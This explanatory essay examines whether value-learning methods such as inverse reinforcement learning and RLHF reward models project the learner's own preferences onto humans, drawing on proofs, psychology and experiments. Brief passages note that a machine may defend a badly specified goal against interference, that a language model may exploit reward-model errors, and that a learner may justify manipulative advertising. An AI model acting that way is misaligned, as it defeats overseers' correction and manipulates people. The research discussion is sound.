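# Do Value-Learning Methods Project the Learner's Own Preferences onto Humans?

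## How a learner infers what people want, and where its own preferences can enter

Value-learning methods infer what people want from evidence, usually what they do or choose. Artificial intelligence researchers use these methods because designers can rarely write down a goal completely and correctly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a capable machine pursuing a badly written goal may defend that goal against attempts to interfere. A machine that uses value learning estimates the goal from human behaviour instead of being given a fixed one.

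Suppose a household robot watches two people, Ruth and Omar, who cook dinner on alternate nights. Ruth puts chilli in the stew and Omar leaves it out. The robot will soon have to cook for each of them. Their choices suggest that Ruth likes hot food and Omar likes mild, but Omar may have run out of chilli, forgotten it, or had a guest to feed. A learner needs assumptions about Omar to interpret the missing chilli, and a learner that loves chilli might assume that he does too and conclude that he forgot it.

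A learner projects when its own preferences, ways of planning or concepts shape what it infers about someone else's preferences. The learner can be a person, a robot or a language model. Whether a machine learning method projects depends on whether and where the learner's own preferences could enter the inference.

### From dinners to a reward function

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. Ruth's might give 1 to a spicy stew and 0 to a mild one, and Omar's might do the reverse. Nobody can observe these numbers, and Ruth couldn't write hers down even if the robot asked.

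Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". For example, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human and a robot prepare a meal together while the robot infers which recipe the human wants.

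Preference learning uses choices between options, usually pairs. For example, the robot holds up two recipe cards and Ruth points to one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both this and a dinner Ruth cooks as choices from a set. The first set is the two cards she can see, and the second is every dinner she could have cooked that night, although nobody lists them. The same treatment covers less obvious evidence, such as Omar hitting the off switch as the robot tips the chilli jar. He has chosen stopping the robot over letting it continue, and the robot can treat that as evidence that he doesn't want the chilli.

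In its Bayesian form the inference reads

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) · P(r)

where r is a candidate reward function and D is the record of what the person did. P(r) is the prior, the learner's belief about the person's preferences before seeing any data. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of those dinners if r were the person's true reward function. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior, the learner's belief afterwards.

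To compute the likelihood, the learner needs a choice model: an assumed link from a person's reward function to that person's actions. The usual one makes people noisily rational. They tend to do what serves them best, with slips:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. For a single choice, the value is the reward of the outcome. In a task with many steps, such as cooking, a step like peeling onions may bring no reward itself, so the value of each step includes all the reward that can follow from it. The learner then multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps to get the probability of the whole sequence. Bayesian versions of IRL have long worked this way, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still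 adopts the rule as the standard model of the person.

Suppose there are only two candidates for Ruth's reward function. Under the first, a hot stew is worth 1 and a mild stew 0; under the second, the values are swapped. With β at 1, chilli is 73% likely on any given night under the first candidate and 27% likely under the second. A robot that starts out thinking the two are equally likely will be 73% sure that Ruth likes heat after one hot dinner, and 95% sure after three in a row. If β were 5, it would be more than 99% sure after one, and if β were 0, it would learn nothing even from a year of dinners.

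There are decent reasons for the rule. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for a good enough option instead of holding out for the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several more, but also points out that the rule only allows for random errors. Real people also err consistently in one direction, as when they fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

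### From recipe cards to reward models

For pairs of options, the noisily rational rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, and the rewards are scaled to absorb β. If Ruth's reward for lentil curry exceeds her reward for pasta by 2, she picks the curry 88% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

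Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula to language models. Suppose the kitchen robot answers in text and writes two recipes for one request. A person picks the better one. From many such choices, engineers train a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they usually build it from an existing language model plus a small added layer that converts the network's final internal state into the score. Training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the order is wrong. The reward model then scores new answers in place of the person. A language model that can already follow instructions writes these answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to get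 high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to raise its score without limit would exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Developers have since added many other training stages, some of which reward a model for answers that a program can check, but human choices remain part of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through outside platforms. Researchers often treat reward modelling and IRL as separate fields because the engineering differs so much, but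 Lambert notes that the high-level problem is the same.

### Four ways in

Bayes' rule contains Ruth's candidate reward functions, her dinners, a prior and a choice model, but no term for the robot's own reward. The learner in classical IRL observes Ruth and estimates her reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a related mistake, in which a robot that watches people in the morning ends up wanting coffee itself instead of just learning that they want it. The paper's remedy is to make the robot's payoff equal to the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, so that the robot, in Russell's words, "has no interests of its own".

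This remedy keeps the machine from adopting the person's preferences as its own. Projection would instead let the learner's preferences influence its model of the person. Even a robot with no preferences of its own can have a model shaped by someone else's preferences. Either influence has to enter through a part of the inference that the evidence does not supply.

The prior is the most obvious place for a learner's own preferences to enter. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior, which treats all reward functions as equally likely, and notes that other priors could include knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. A human cook who loves chilli could instead base the prior on personal taste, and assign a 90% probability to Omar liking heat before seeing him cook. With β still at 1, the cook's estimate would fall to 77% after Omar made one mild dinner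 and to 6% after five.

Evidence can correct a lopsided prior, but only on questions the evidence bears on. If dinner is always at seven, the cook can't learn whether Omar minds eating late, and so goes on relying on their own view of late meals. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a person compares two routes across a room that both reach the goal. The choice may show a wish to keep off the rug, but it carries no information about the goal. If a prior gives the truth zero probability, no evidence can correct it. Russell therefore attaches conditions on the prior to the result that a robot of this kind has non-negative value to the human. Projection can still be accurate, because Omar may in fact share the cook's taste.

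More data may not help if the choice model is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes an IRL algorithm as assuming a model of how preferences produce behaviour, then using it to work backwards from behaviour to preferences. A learner that assumes everyone plans as it does will use the wrong model for people who plan differently. Suppose Omar wants to make stock for Sunday but puts it off every evening until Saturday. A robot that never procrastinates, and assumes Omar doesn't either, will have concluded by Thursday that he does not care much about stock, because someone who never procrastinates would make it on the first evening or never.

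Steinhardt and Evans describe the same pattern in a tedious writing task. When the person does the work on the last day, the mistaken learner can explain the whole sequence only as noise, and its estimate falls back almost to the prior. They also warn about actions that the person could not have taken. If the robot assumes that Omar had saffron when the jar was empty, it will take his not using it as a sign that he dislikes it. Watching for longer may not expose such mistakes, because different combinations of reward function and choice model can produce identical behaviour.

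People also act on their beliefs, which may differ from what the learner knows. Ruth seasons the stew from the jar marked "sweet paprika", but the robot saw Omar refill it with chilli last week. If the robot assumes Ruth knew this too, it will take the hot stew as evidence that she wanted it hot. *Where Do You Think You're Going? (2018)* is based on this kind of case, where actions that look poor in the real world may be nearly optimal under the person's mistaken idea of how the world works.

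The learner's concepts can also affect what it infers, because it has to describe outcomes in some vocabulary before it can assign values to them. A robot that describes dinners by heat, cost and cooking time can learn only how much a person cares about each of those. If Ruth makes a stew because her grandmother made it, the robot will infer that she likes cheap, slow-cooked, hot food. It makes this mistake because it assumes she judges dinners by the same features it uses, whether or not it likes such food itself.

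The last way a learner's own preferences can enter is specific to learned networks. A reward model starts from a base model, a language model already trained on a great deal of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model inherits the base model's internal representations. Before anyone in the kitchen compares two recipes, the network may already lean towards, say, the comforting dish over the impressive one. That lean works rather like a prior, except that nobody chose it and it isn't in the training objective. Whether it is a preference in the sense that Ruth has preferences is open to dispute, but projection requires only that it can change the scores. The same lean can also affect the answer when someone skips the reward model and asks a language model what Ruth would like for dinner.

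### Projection and pooling

A learner can also get Ruth and Omar wrong without projecting anything. Suppose the robot has no tastes, a uniform prior and an accurate choice model for each cook, but stores every dinner in one file marked "household". Half the dinners are hot and half are mild, so the single reward function that fits them best assigns hot and mild stew the same reward, though neither cook values them equally. Fitting one reward function to data from many people, as if they all wanted the same thing, is called pooling. Pooling is common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that applied alignment techniques typically aggregate preferences across individuals. What the resulting reward function represents when those individuals disagree is a separate mathematical question.

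Suppose the learner is the chilli-loving cook instead of the robot. The cook is staying as a houseguest and keeps separate notes on each host, starting with a 90% estimate that each likes heat. After one dinner from each, the estimate is 96% for Ruth and 77% for Omar. The cook has projected, because both estimates lean towards the cook's own taste, but has not pooled the hosts' data, because each estimate uses separate evidence.

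Projection assumes that people resemble the learner, while pooling assumes that they resemble each other. If everyone closely resembled the learner, they would also resemble each other, but the reverse doesn't follow. The members of a household could agree on every dish and share none of the learner's tastes. A reward model can involve both assumptions at once, because a single network is trained on comparisons from many people and built on a base model that has its own bias.

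One can separate the two in practice by keeping the same dinners and replacing the learner. A guest who hates chilli, and therefore starts both pages at 10%, would end the two evenings at 23% for Ruth and 4% for Omar. A second robot with a uniform prior and a single household file would reach the same tie as the first robot.

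## Theory: what must be assumed before behaviour reveals preferences

Suppose the robot has watched Omar for so long that it can predict what he would cook in any situation, including situations that never arise. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot still can't work out what Omar wants unless it assumes something about how he turns his wishes into actions.

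### One policy fits every reward function

The proof represents a person with three objects. The policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p is a choice model that turns each reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The noisily rational rule does the same, but returns probabilities instead of definite actions. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

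Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Whether Omar wants mild stew, hot stew or a ruined dinner, this planner would produce exactly the dinners he cooks. Conversely, any planner that can produce π is compatible with some reward function. A robot that wrongly assumes Omar plans as it does may therefore find a reward function that fits his behaviour perfectly, with no sign that the assumption is wrong.

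In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

and it has no value until the learner decides how probable each planner is. Mindermann and Armstrong treat this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

IRL has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling a reward function, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the order of preferences. The learner can distinguish some reward functions that look the same in one environment by watching an optimal agent in others. Observing Omar in more environments wouldn't help here, because the learner already knows what he would do in all of them.

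The robot also can't guarantee itself low regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that its own policy earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that whatever policy a learner follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. Omar's behaviour rules out no reward function, so the robot can't rule out that one. A NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper that made this argument thought this step added little to Everitt's theorem and that the paper's real contribution came after it.

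### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores its input sounds contrived, so a preference for simplicity might seem enough to get rid of it. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, three absurd accounts of Omar are about as simple as any account can be:

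- Omar wants nothing. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner returns π regardless.
- Omar wants to do exactly what he does. His reward function gives 1 to the action he takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Omar hates everything he does. His reward function gives −1 to each action he takes and 0 to the rest, and an anti-greedy planner picks the lowest.

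A program can build all three absurd pairs from any other compatible pair by applying p to R to get π, then wrapping π in a planner or a reward function with a few more lines of code. The simplest compatible pair therefore can't be much simpler than these three. To make "much" precise, Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language c-reasonable if such operations never lengthen the shortest program by more than c. In such a language, the complexity of each absurd pair is within c of the minimum.

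Reversing the true reward function gives a more troublesome rival pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. This pair describes a man whose preferences are the opposite of the real Omar's, and who fails at his goals exactly as reliably as Omar succeeds. Its program is the true pair's program with two negations added.

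Under the noisily rational rule, Ruth had a 73% chance of using chilli when a hot stew was worth 1 to her, a mild one 0, and β was 1. The chance is the same if a hot stew is worth −1 and β is −1, so no number of dinners can distinguish the two explanations. Modellers exclude the second by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that Ruth tends to get what she wants. This is sensible, but it is a normative assumption, since observing her dinners cannot support it. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that when two theories make identical predictions, data never change their relative probability.

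All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true account of Omar and every rival account takes a million characters, although they would already have to know what Omar wants. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that the choice of language matters, and add that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

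The size of c also matters, because under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program, a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. The same NIPS reviewer objected to an earlier version of the proof that its constant could be large, in which case the result would mean little. The objection has some force for the absurd pairs but less for the reversed one, which adds only a couple of minus signs in most languages people actually use. Any advantage the true pair does get comes from the choice of language rather than from Omar's behaviour.

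Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers counting a program's running time as well as its length. This doesn't rule out the account in which Omar wants nothing, because running it takes about as long as running π. The other two absurd accounts also remain if the planner can read the reward function's code, not just its outputs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each absurd pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures of them.

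### Is there a fact about what Omar wants?

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible account of Omar, the one most people would accept, is much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to specify how strongly each bias affects him in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong later made the case more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than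 behaviour does, so something else has to supply the rest.

An obvious objection is that the sensible account could be very complex and still be the simplest one available, since Omar's behaviour is also complex. If his brain really does pursue certain wishes with certain biases, describing them may be the shortest way to generate his behaviour. The reasoning this objection challenges would also seem to cause problems for physics. One could always "explain" the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens next, yet physicists have not given up on finding better laws.

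This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't make simplicity a workable method, because the reversed account would still be only a few characters longer. The comparison with physics is also loose. An experiment under new conditions can expose a bad law, but it can't distinguish between the compatible pairs, because they all make the same predictions about what Omar would do under any conditions.

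A reader called Veedrac raised a different objection, which Armstrong quotes and answers in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019). Veedrac suggested that even if simplicity can't distinguish between two abstract pairs, it might distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replies that "Omar prefers mild food" is an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people predict things by choosing to treat them as rational agents. On this view, a superintelligent machine could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

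Someone who thinks preferences exist in the brain will not accept this, and might propose looking for them there. The 2017 version of the paper uses a hand of poker to consider this option. Alice calls with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat with only one unlikely holding. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he is ahead. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but Alice's reasoning would differ, because she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. An observer who could read the steps in her reasoning could tell which reward function she had, but only if they also knew which part of her brain represented "chance of winning". That is another assumption, though perhaps an easier one to test.

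The choice of planner also has practical consequences. Suppose a company shows Omar manipulative advertisements for chilli sauce and he starts to buy it. He may be rational and now want chilli sauce, or the advertisements may have overridden his judgement while he still wants mild food. Both explanations fit everything he does, but a machine that adopts the first has a reason to make more advertisements.

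### How people manage it anyway

Ruth knows perfectly well that Omar likes mild food. If she asks him, he agrees, and she can use the knowledge to predict what he'll order in a restaurant. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, and Armstrong takes it up in *Is my result wrong*. His answer is that Ruth isn't working from behaviour alone. Evolution has equipped people with what he calls an empathy module, E, which turns a record of someone's behaviour into an estimate of their preferences, and a prediction module that uses the estimate to work out what they will do next. The modules differ little between people. For observers H and J watching a person K,

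E_H(behaviour of K) ≈ E_J(behaviour of K) ≈ E_K(K's own inner history)

The first approximate equality holds because observers resemble each other, which explains why Ruth and her sister agree about Omar. The second holds because the observers also resemble Omar, which explains why they're right, at least by his own account. Agreement alone proves little, since two cooks who love chilli could both wrongly conclude that Omar forgot the chilli.

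On Armstrong's account, human success rests on a fairly modest kind of projection. Ruth needs to share Omar's way of getting from wishes to actions and his sense of which actions are slips, but not his taste. Armstrong expects this to fail for minds unlike ours and for people who have radically modified themselves. The modules vary even among ordinary humans. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. Armstrong also argues that empathy seems simple to people only because they already have the machinery for it. For an agent without that machinery, an explanation in terms of human wishes may be more complex than one that treats everybody as rational.

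Philosophers had proposed something similar decades earlier. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately introduced simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman did much to develop it. The theory holds that people understand other minds mainly by using their own as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines being in her opponent's place. She uses her own decision-making to work out what she would do with the opponent's beliefs and goals, then attributes that decision to the opponent.

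Simulation of this kind runs forwards, from goals to a decision. To infer preferences, the player would have to run it in reverse, trying different goals until the simulated move matched her opponent's actual move. This is IRL with the player's own mind as the planner. It can go wrong because she has left some of her own goals in the simulation, or because her opponent makes decisions differently. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for adjustments "for evident disparities" such as skill, but the player can't adjust for a difference she hasn't noticed. Susan Hurley defines simulation as reusing one's own mental machinery, and Goldman objects that the result must also resemble the other person's state of mind. The distinction matters for a learner because reusing the machinery doesn't guarantee the resemblance.

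Theory-theory, the main rival to simulation theory, holds that people understand others by applying general knowledge about how minds work. An observer who did this could understand someone quite unlike herself if her knowledge were good enough. How much people actually project is a question for experiments.

The assumptions can also enter a machine without anyone deciding to put them there. Armstrong describes programmers who build a detector for clickbait. They collect examples, train a network, and adjust its settings until the results look right. Clickbait is an article that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read, so the programmers use their own empathy modules both to choose the examples and to decide what looks right. Armstrong says that they are injecting their own judgements into the system, though they may think of this as debugging. He doesn't object to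 that where most people would judge alike, but he expects such a detector to do badly in unfamiliar situations and sometimes with unfamiliar people. The detector has no preferences, and it projects the programmers' idea of what other people want.

A comment under the essay takes a more relaxed view, comparing values to the files on a computer. A physicist could describe the computer completely without mentioning files, and could even "prove" that it has none, yet a rough definition such as "what the file viewer shows" works well enough. Values could likewise be roughly defined as whatever a person's actions serve better than most alternative actions would. This seems right but incomplete. The definition is itself a normative assumption, and it doesn't allow for someone who reliably acts against their own interests.

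### The same gap in comparisons

Preference learning has even less to go on than a full policy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a near-even split between two answers means that their rewards are nearly equal. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one answer might instead be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Xing models the log odds of choosing i over j, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing i divided by the probability of choosing j, as

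ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Here R is the reward that the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how much attention the comparison gets. The default η covers influences such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Together, β and η serve as the planner.

For any rewards v and any levels of attention βᵢⱼ, setting the defaults to ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) reproduces the choices exactly, because the defaults absorb whatever the rewards fail to explain. The defaults work much like the planner that ignores its input. If the learner assumes there are no defaults, the choices reveal which option of each pair the person prefers, but not by how much. If the person chooses one option 60% of the time, the reward difference could be 0.4 with β at 1 or 4 with β at 0.1.

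Not knowing the size of the differences can lead to the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Every majority is correct, but the merits of A are harder to see. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A a score of about 1.0 and B about 1.1, with C at 0, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. Collecting more comparisons increases the learner's confidence in this wrong order.

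If a single set of scores explains the choices, the log odds must add up to zero around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a nonzero sum can reveal this kind of distortion. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the part that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where any misfit was due to chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention might explain the misfit, and so might pooling votes from many people and many prompts.

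Evidence other than choices can supply some of the missing information. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while each response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experimenters knew the right answers because they had set the angles. To infer preferences from response times, a learner would have to assume that people also take longer to choose when they value the options almost equally.

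### When one's own preference is a fair guess

A learner that has to assume something about a person's preferences might start from its own. How well this works depends on how the learner compares with other people. Let each person have a score for how much they prefer hot stew to mild, where zero means indifference and a negative score means they prefer mild. Suppose these scores have mean μ and variance s² across the population, and the learner wants to guess the score of a person drawn at random. The expected squared error is then as follows.

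| What the learner guesses | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Its own preference, if the learner is another random person | 2s² |
| Zero | μ² + s² |
| The population mean | s² |
| Its own preference m, if the learner is a machine with a fixed preference | (m − μ)² + s² |

Every row includes s² because people differ and no single guess can suit them all. The remainder is the squared distance between the guess and the population mean. When a random person guesses from their own preferences, that squared distance averages s², so the total average squared error is 2s².

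If the average preference μ is 2 and the standard deviation s is 1, a person who guesses from their own taste has an expected squared error of 2, compared with 5 for someone who assumes indifference. If μ is only 0.5, guessing from one's own taste still gives an error of 2, but assuming indifference gives 1.25. Projection is more accurate than a neutral guess when the average preference is further from zero than people typically are from the average.

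In the machine's row, (m − μ)² is the error from projecting the machine's own preference, and s² is the error from pooling, or giving everyone the same answer. Guessing the mean instead would eliminate the first error but not the second. Because the machine was not drawn from the population, m may be far from μ. If m is within s of μ, the machine's expected error is lower than that of a typical person who guesses from their own preference. If m is 3s away, the machine's expected error is 10s², five times that person's.

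Guessing the mean is best in this table, but a learner often doesn't know the mean, and its own preference may be evidence about it. Psychologists long regarded it as an error when people overestimate how many others share their choices, and called this the "false consensus effect". Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, recount how Robyn Dawes challenged this view in 1989 by reanalysing the data from the study that had named the effect and arguing that its participants were right to think their own choices common. Dawes (1999) reasons that how common a trait is correlates with whether any given individual has it, and correlation works both ways, so one case is evidence about the population even when the case is oneself.

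Suppose the chilli-loving cook starts out considering every proportion of people who like chilli, from none to all, equally likely. Updating on the cook's own taste with Bayes' rule then gives a two-thirds probability that the next person likes it. So the cook's taste is evidence about other people's, but it doesn't justify the 90% that the cook assumed about Omar. It should also count for no more than anyone else's. If the cook learns that 5 of 20 strangers like chilli, the probability for the next person is 30% with the cook's own taste included and 27% without it.

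The same logic applies to the numerical scale. Suppose the cook's best guess of the mean is zero, and the cook's uncertainty about the mean has variance s². The best estimate for the next person is then halfway between zero and the cook's own preference. Its expected squared error is 1.5s², compared with 2s² for either full projection or guessing zero.

Projection tends to point in the right direction because most people are in the majority most of the time. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with film actors. Suppose 70% of filmgoers like each of actors A and B, 30% like each of C and D, and tastes for different actors are independent. Then 65% of people have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' general popularity, and only 8% have tastes that correlate negatively. But this doesn't tell people how far to project. Somebody who likes A, B and C could guess that each of them is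 popular with 80% of people, which is too high even for A and B, or with 60%, which is too low for those two. The ranking would be the same either way. In their own experiments, Krueger and Clement found that people projected more than the evidence justified.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much projection would have made people's predictions most accurate. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. They already assumed a lot of agreement, yet 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes even more weight. Projecting too much was most common among those predicting consumers, at 63%, compared with 24% for spouses and 16% for fellow students.

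Correlated preferences may explain this. If the observer's and target's preferences have correlation ρ, as spouses' might, the expected error of guessing from oneself falls from 2s² to 2s²(1 − ρ). When ρ exceeds one half, this is better than guessing the population mean. Hoch gives another reason: participants had trouble finding other information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best information they had.

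### What more data can correct

With the numerical scale, we can also calculate how quickly evidence corrects a projected prior. Suppose the cook's prior for Omar's preference is a normal distribution with mean 1, the cook's own preference, and variance 1. Omar's true value is 0, and each dinner gives an unbiased reading of it with noise variance 4. After n dinners, the cook's estimate averages 4/(4 + n), which is 0.5 after 4 dinners and 0.1 after 36. A more confident cook, with a prior variance of 0.1, would still average 0.53 after 36 dinners and would need 360 to reach 0.1.

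This projection helps early on. After 4 dinners the cook's expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for someone who has no prior view and simply averages the readings. The prior pulls the estimate towards the wrong value, but with so few dinners it removes more error from noise than it adds. At that stage the cook does better as long as the cook's preference lies within about 1.7 of Omar's.

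More data may not correct a wrong choice model. Suppose Omar adds some chilli out of courtesy to Ruth, so that the readings average 0.8 although his own preference is still 0. A cook who never defers to anybody, and assumes that Omar doesn't either, will mistake the courtesy for taste. The cook's estimate averages 0.9 after 4 dinners, 0.82 after 36 and 0.80 after 396. The cook also grows more confident. After 396 dinners the cook's standard deviation is 0.1, so Omar's true preference is eight standard deviations from the average estimate. A better prior wouldn't have prevented this, because a cook who began at exactly 0 would also end up at 0.8.

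A cook could discover the mistake by watching Omar cook for himself, but only if the cook considered that Omar might have been acting out of courtesy. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the choice model from data along with the reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that they still have to start from some assumption, for example that people are close to noisily rational.

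## Experiments with people who learn another person's preferences

In experiments where people can give money away, those who give more tend to think that others give more too. This is the false consensus effect, which Ross, Greene and House named in 1977. Dawes argued that it needn't be an error, but his argument leaves open how strongly people's own preferences influence their guesses about others, and whether the influence weakens when they get better evidence.

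### Guesses made without evidence

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measure the influence as a slope. In one of their experiments, 300 Americans made nine choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then predicted the average choice of the other participants. For each problem the researchers fitted the line

Pᵢ = α + ρXᵢ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is person i's own choice, Pᵢ is that person's prediction, and εᵢ is noise. The slope ρ is the projection coefficient. If it is 0, people's predictions have nothing to do with their own choices. If it is 1, someone who gives ten tokens more than another participant also predicts an average ten tokens higher.

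Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. In one problem, each person decided how much of 300 tokens to give to a stranger, and ρ was 0.58. Someone who gave 100 tokens more than another participant tended to predict an average gift 58 tokens higher, although both were predicting the same average. The group's average prediction, 68 tokens, was still fairly close to the actual average of 59, because generous people guessed too high, selfish people guessed too low, and the errors largely cancelled out.

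These slopes are probably underestimates, because people's choices are noisy and noise in Xᵢ flattens the line. When the researchers corrected for this in the problems about risk and giving, the estimates rose to between 0.40 and 0.69.

Whether a slope of 0.58 is too high depends on what people knew. Let s² be the variance of individual choices and τ² the variance of a person's uncertainty about the average choice. If both are normal, Bayes' rule gives the person's own choice a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²). A slope of 0.58 would then be right for someone who knows very little about how strangers behave, with a τ² about 1.4 times s². A slope of 0.22 would be right if τ² were only 0.28 times s². The experiment didn't measure τ², so it can't show how much of the projection was justified. Krueger and Clement compared people's projection with the evidence they had and found that people projected too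 much.

### Learning a stranger's taste in snacks

Researchers also can't tell from a single guess whether projection persists after feedback. Earlier studies had found that people's own views still influence their guesses when the evidence points the other way, and Engelmann and Strobel found this particularly when getting the evidence takes effort. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) tested whether enough evidence would remove the influence.

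Hungry participants bid up to £3 for each of 40 snacks. They had a reason to bid honestly, because they might have to buy one of the snacks at the end. They then had to learn which snack a stranger had chosen from each of 20 pairs, and each pair appeared 30 times. Each time, participants guessed the stranger's choice, earned a penny if they were right, and saw a yellow box around one of the two snacks. They knew that the box marked the stranger's choice only 80% of the time.

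The 31 participants made more mistakes on pairs where their own preference differed from the stranger's. This gap was widest at the start and narrowed with feedback, but it remained in the last ten presentations of each pair, when participants had stopped improving. They also responded faster when the answer matched their own preference.

At least part of this apparent projection doesn't depend on any belief about other people. The experimenters gave another 30 people the same task but told them only that one snack in each pair was correct, not that the answers were a stranger's choices. These people made the same pattern of mistakes, and their own preferences influenced their first answers about as strongly. People may simply tend to choose the snack they like.

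Knowing about the stranger did help before any feedback, when the social group was slower and more accurate than the non-social group, apparently because its members considered how popular each snack was. About 90% of participants bid more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, for example, while they were evenly split between a Bounty and sweetcorn. Someone who prefers Polo Fruits may know that this is unusual and guess that the stranger chose the Twix. That guess assumes that people resemble each other. The social group seems to have combined this assumption with the assumption that the stranger resembled them.

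### Why one influence fades and the other persists

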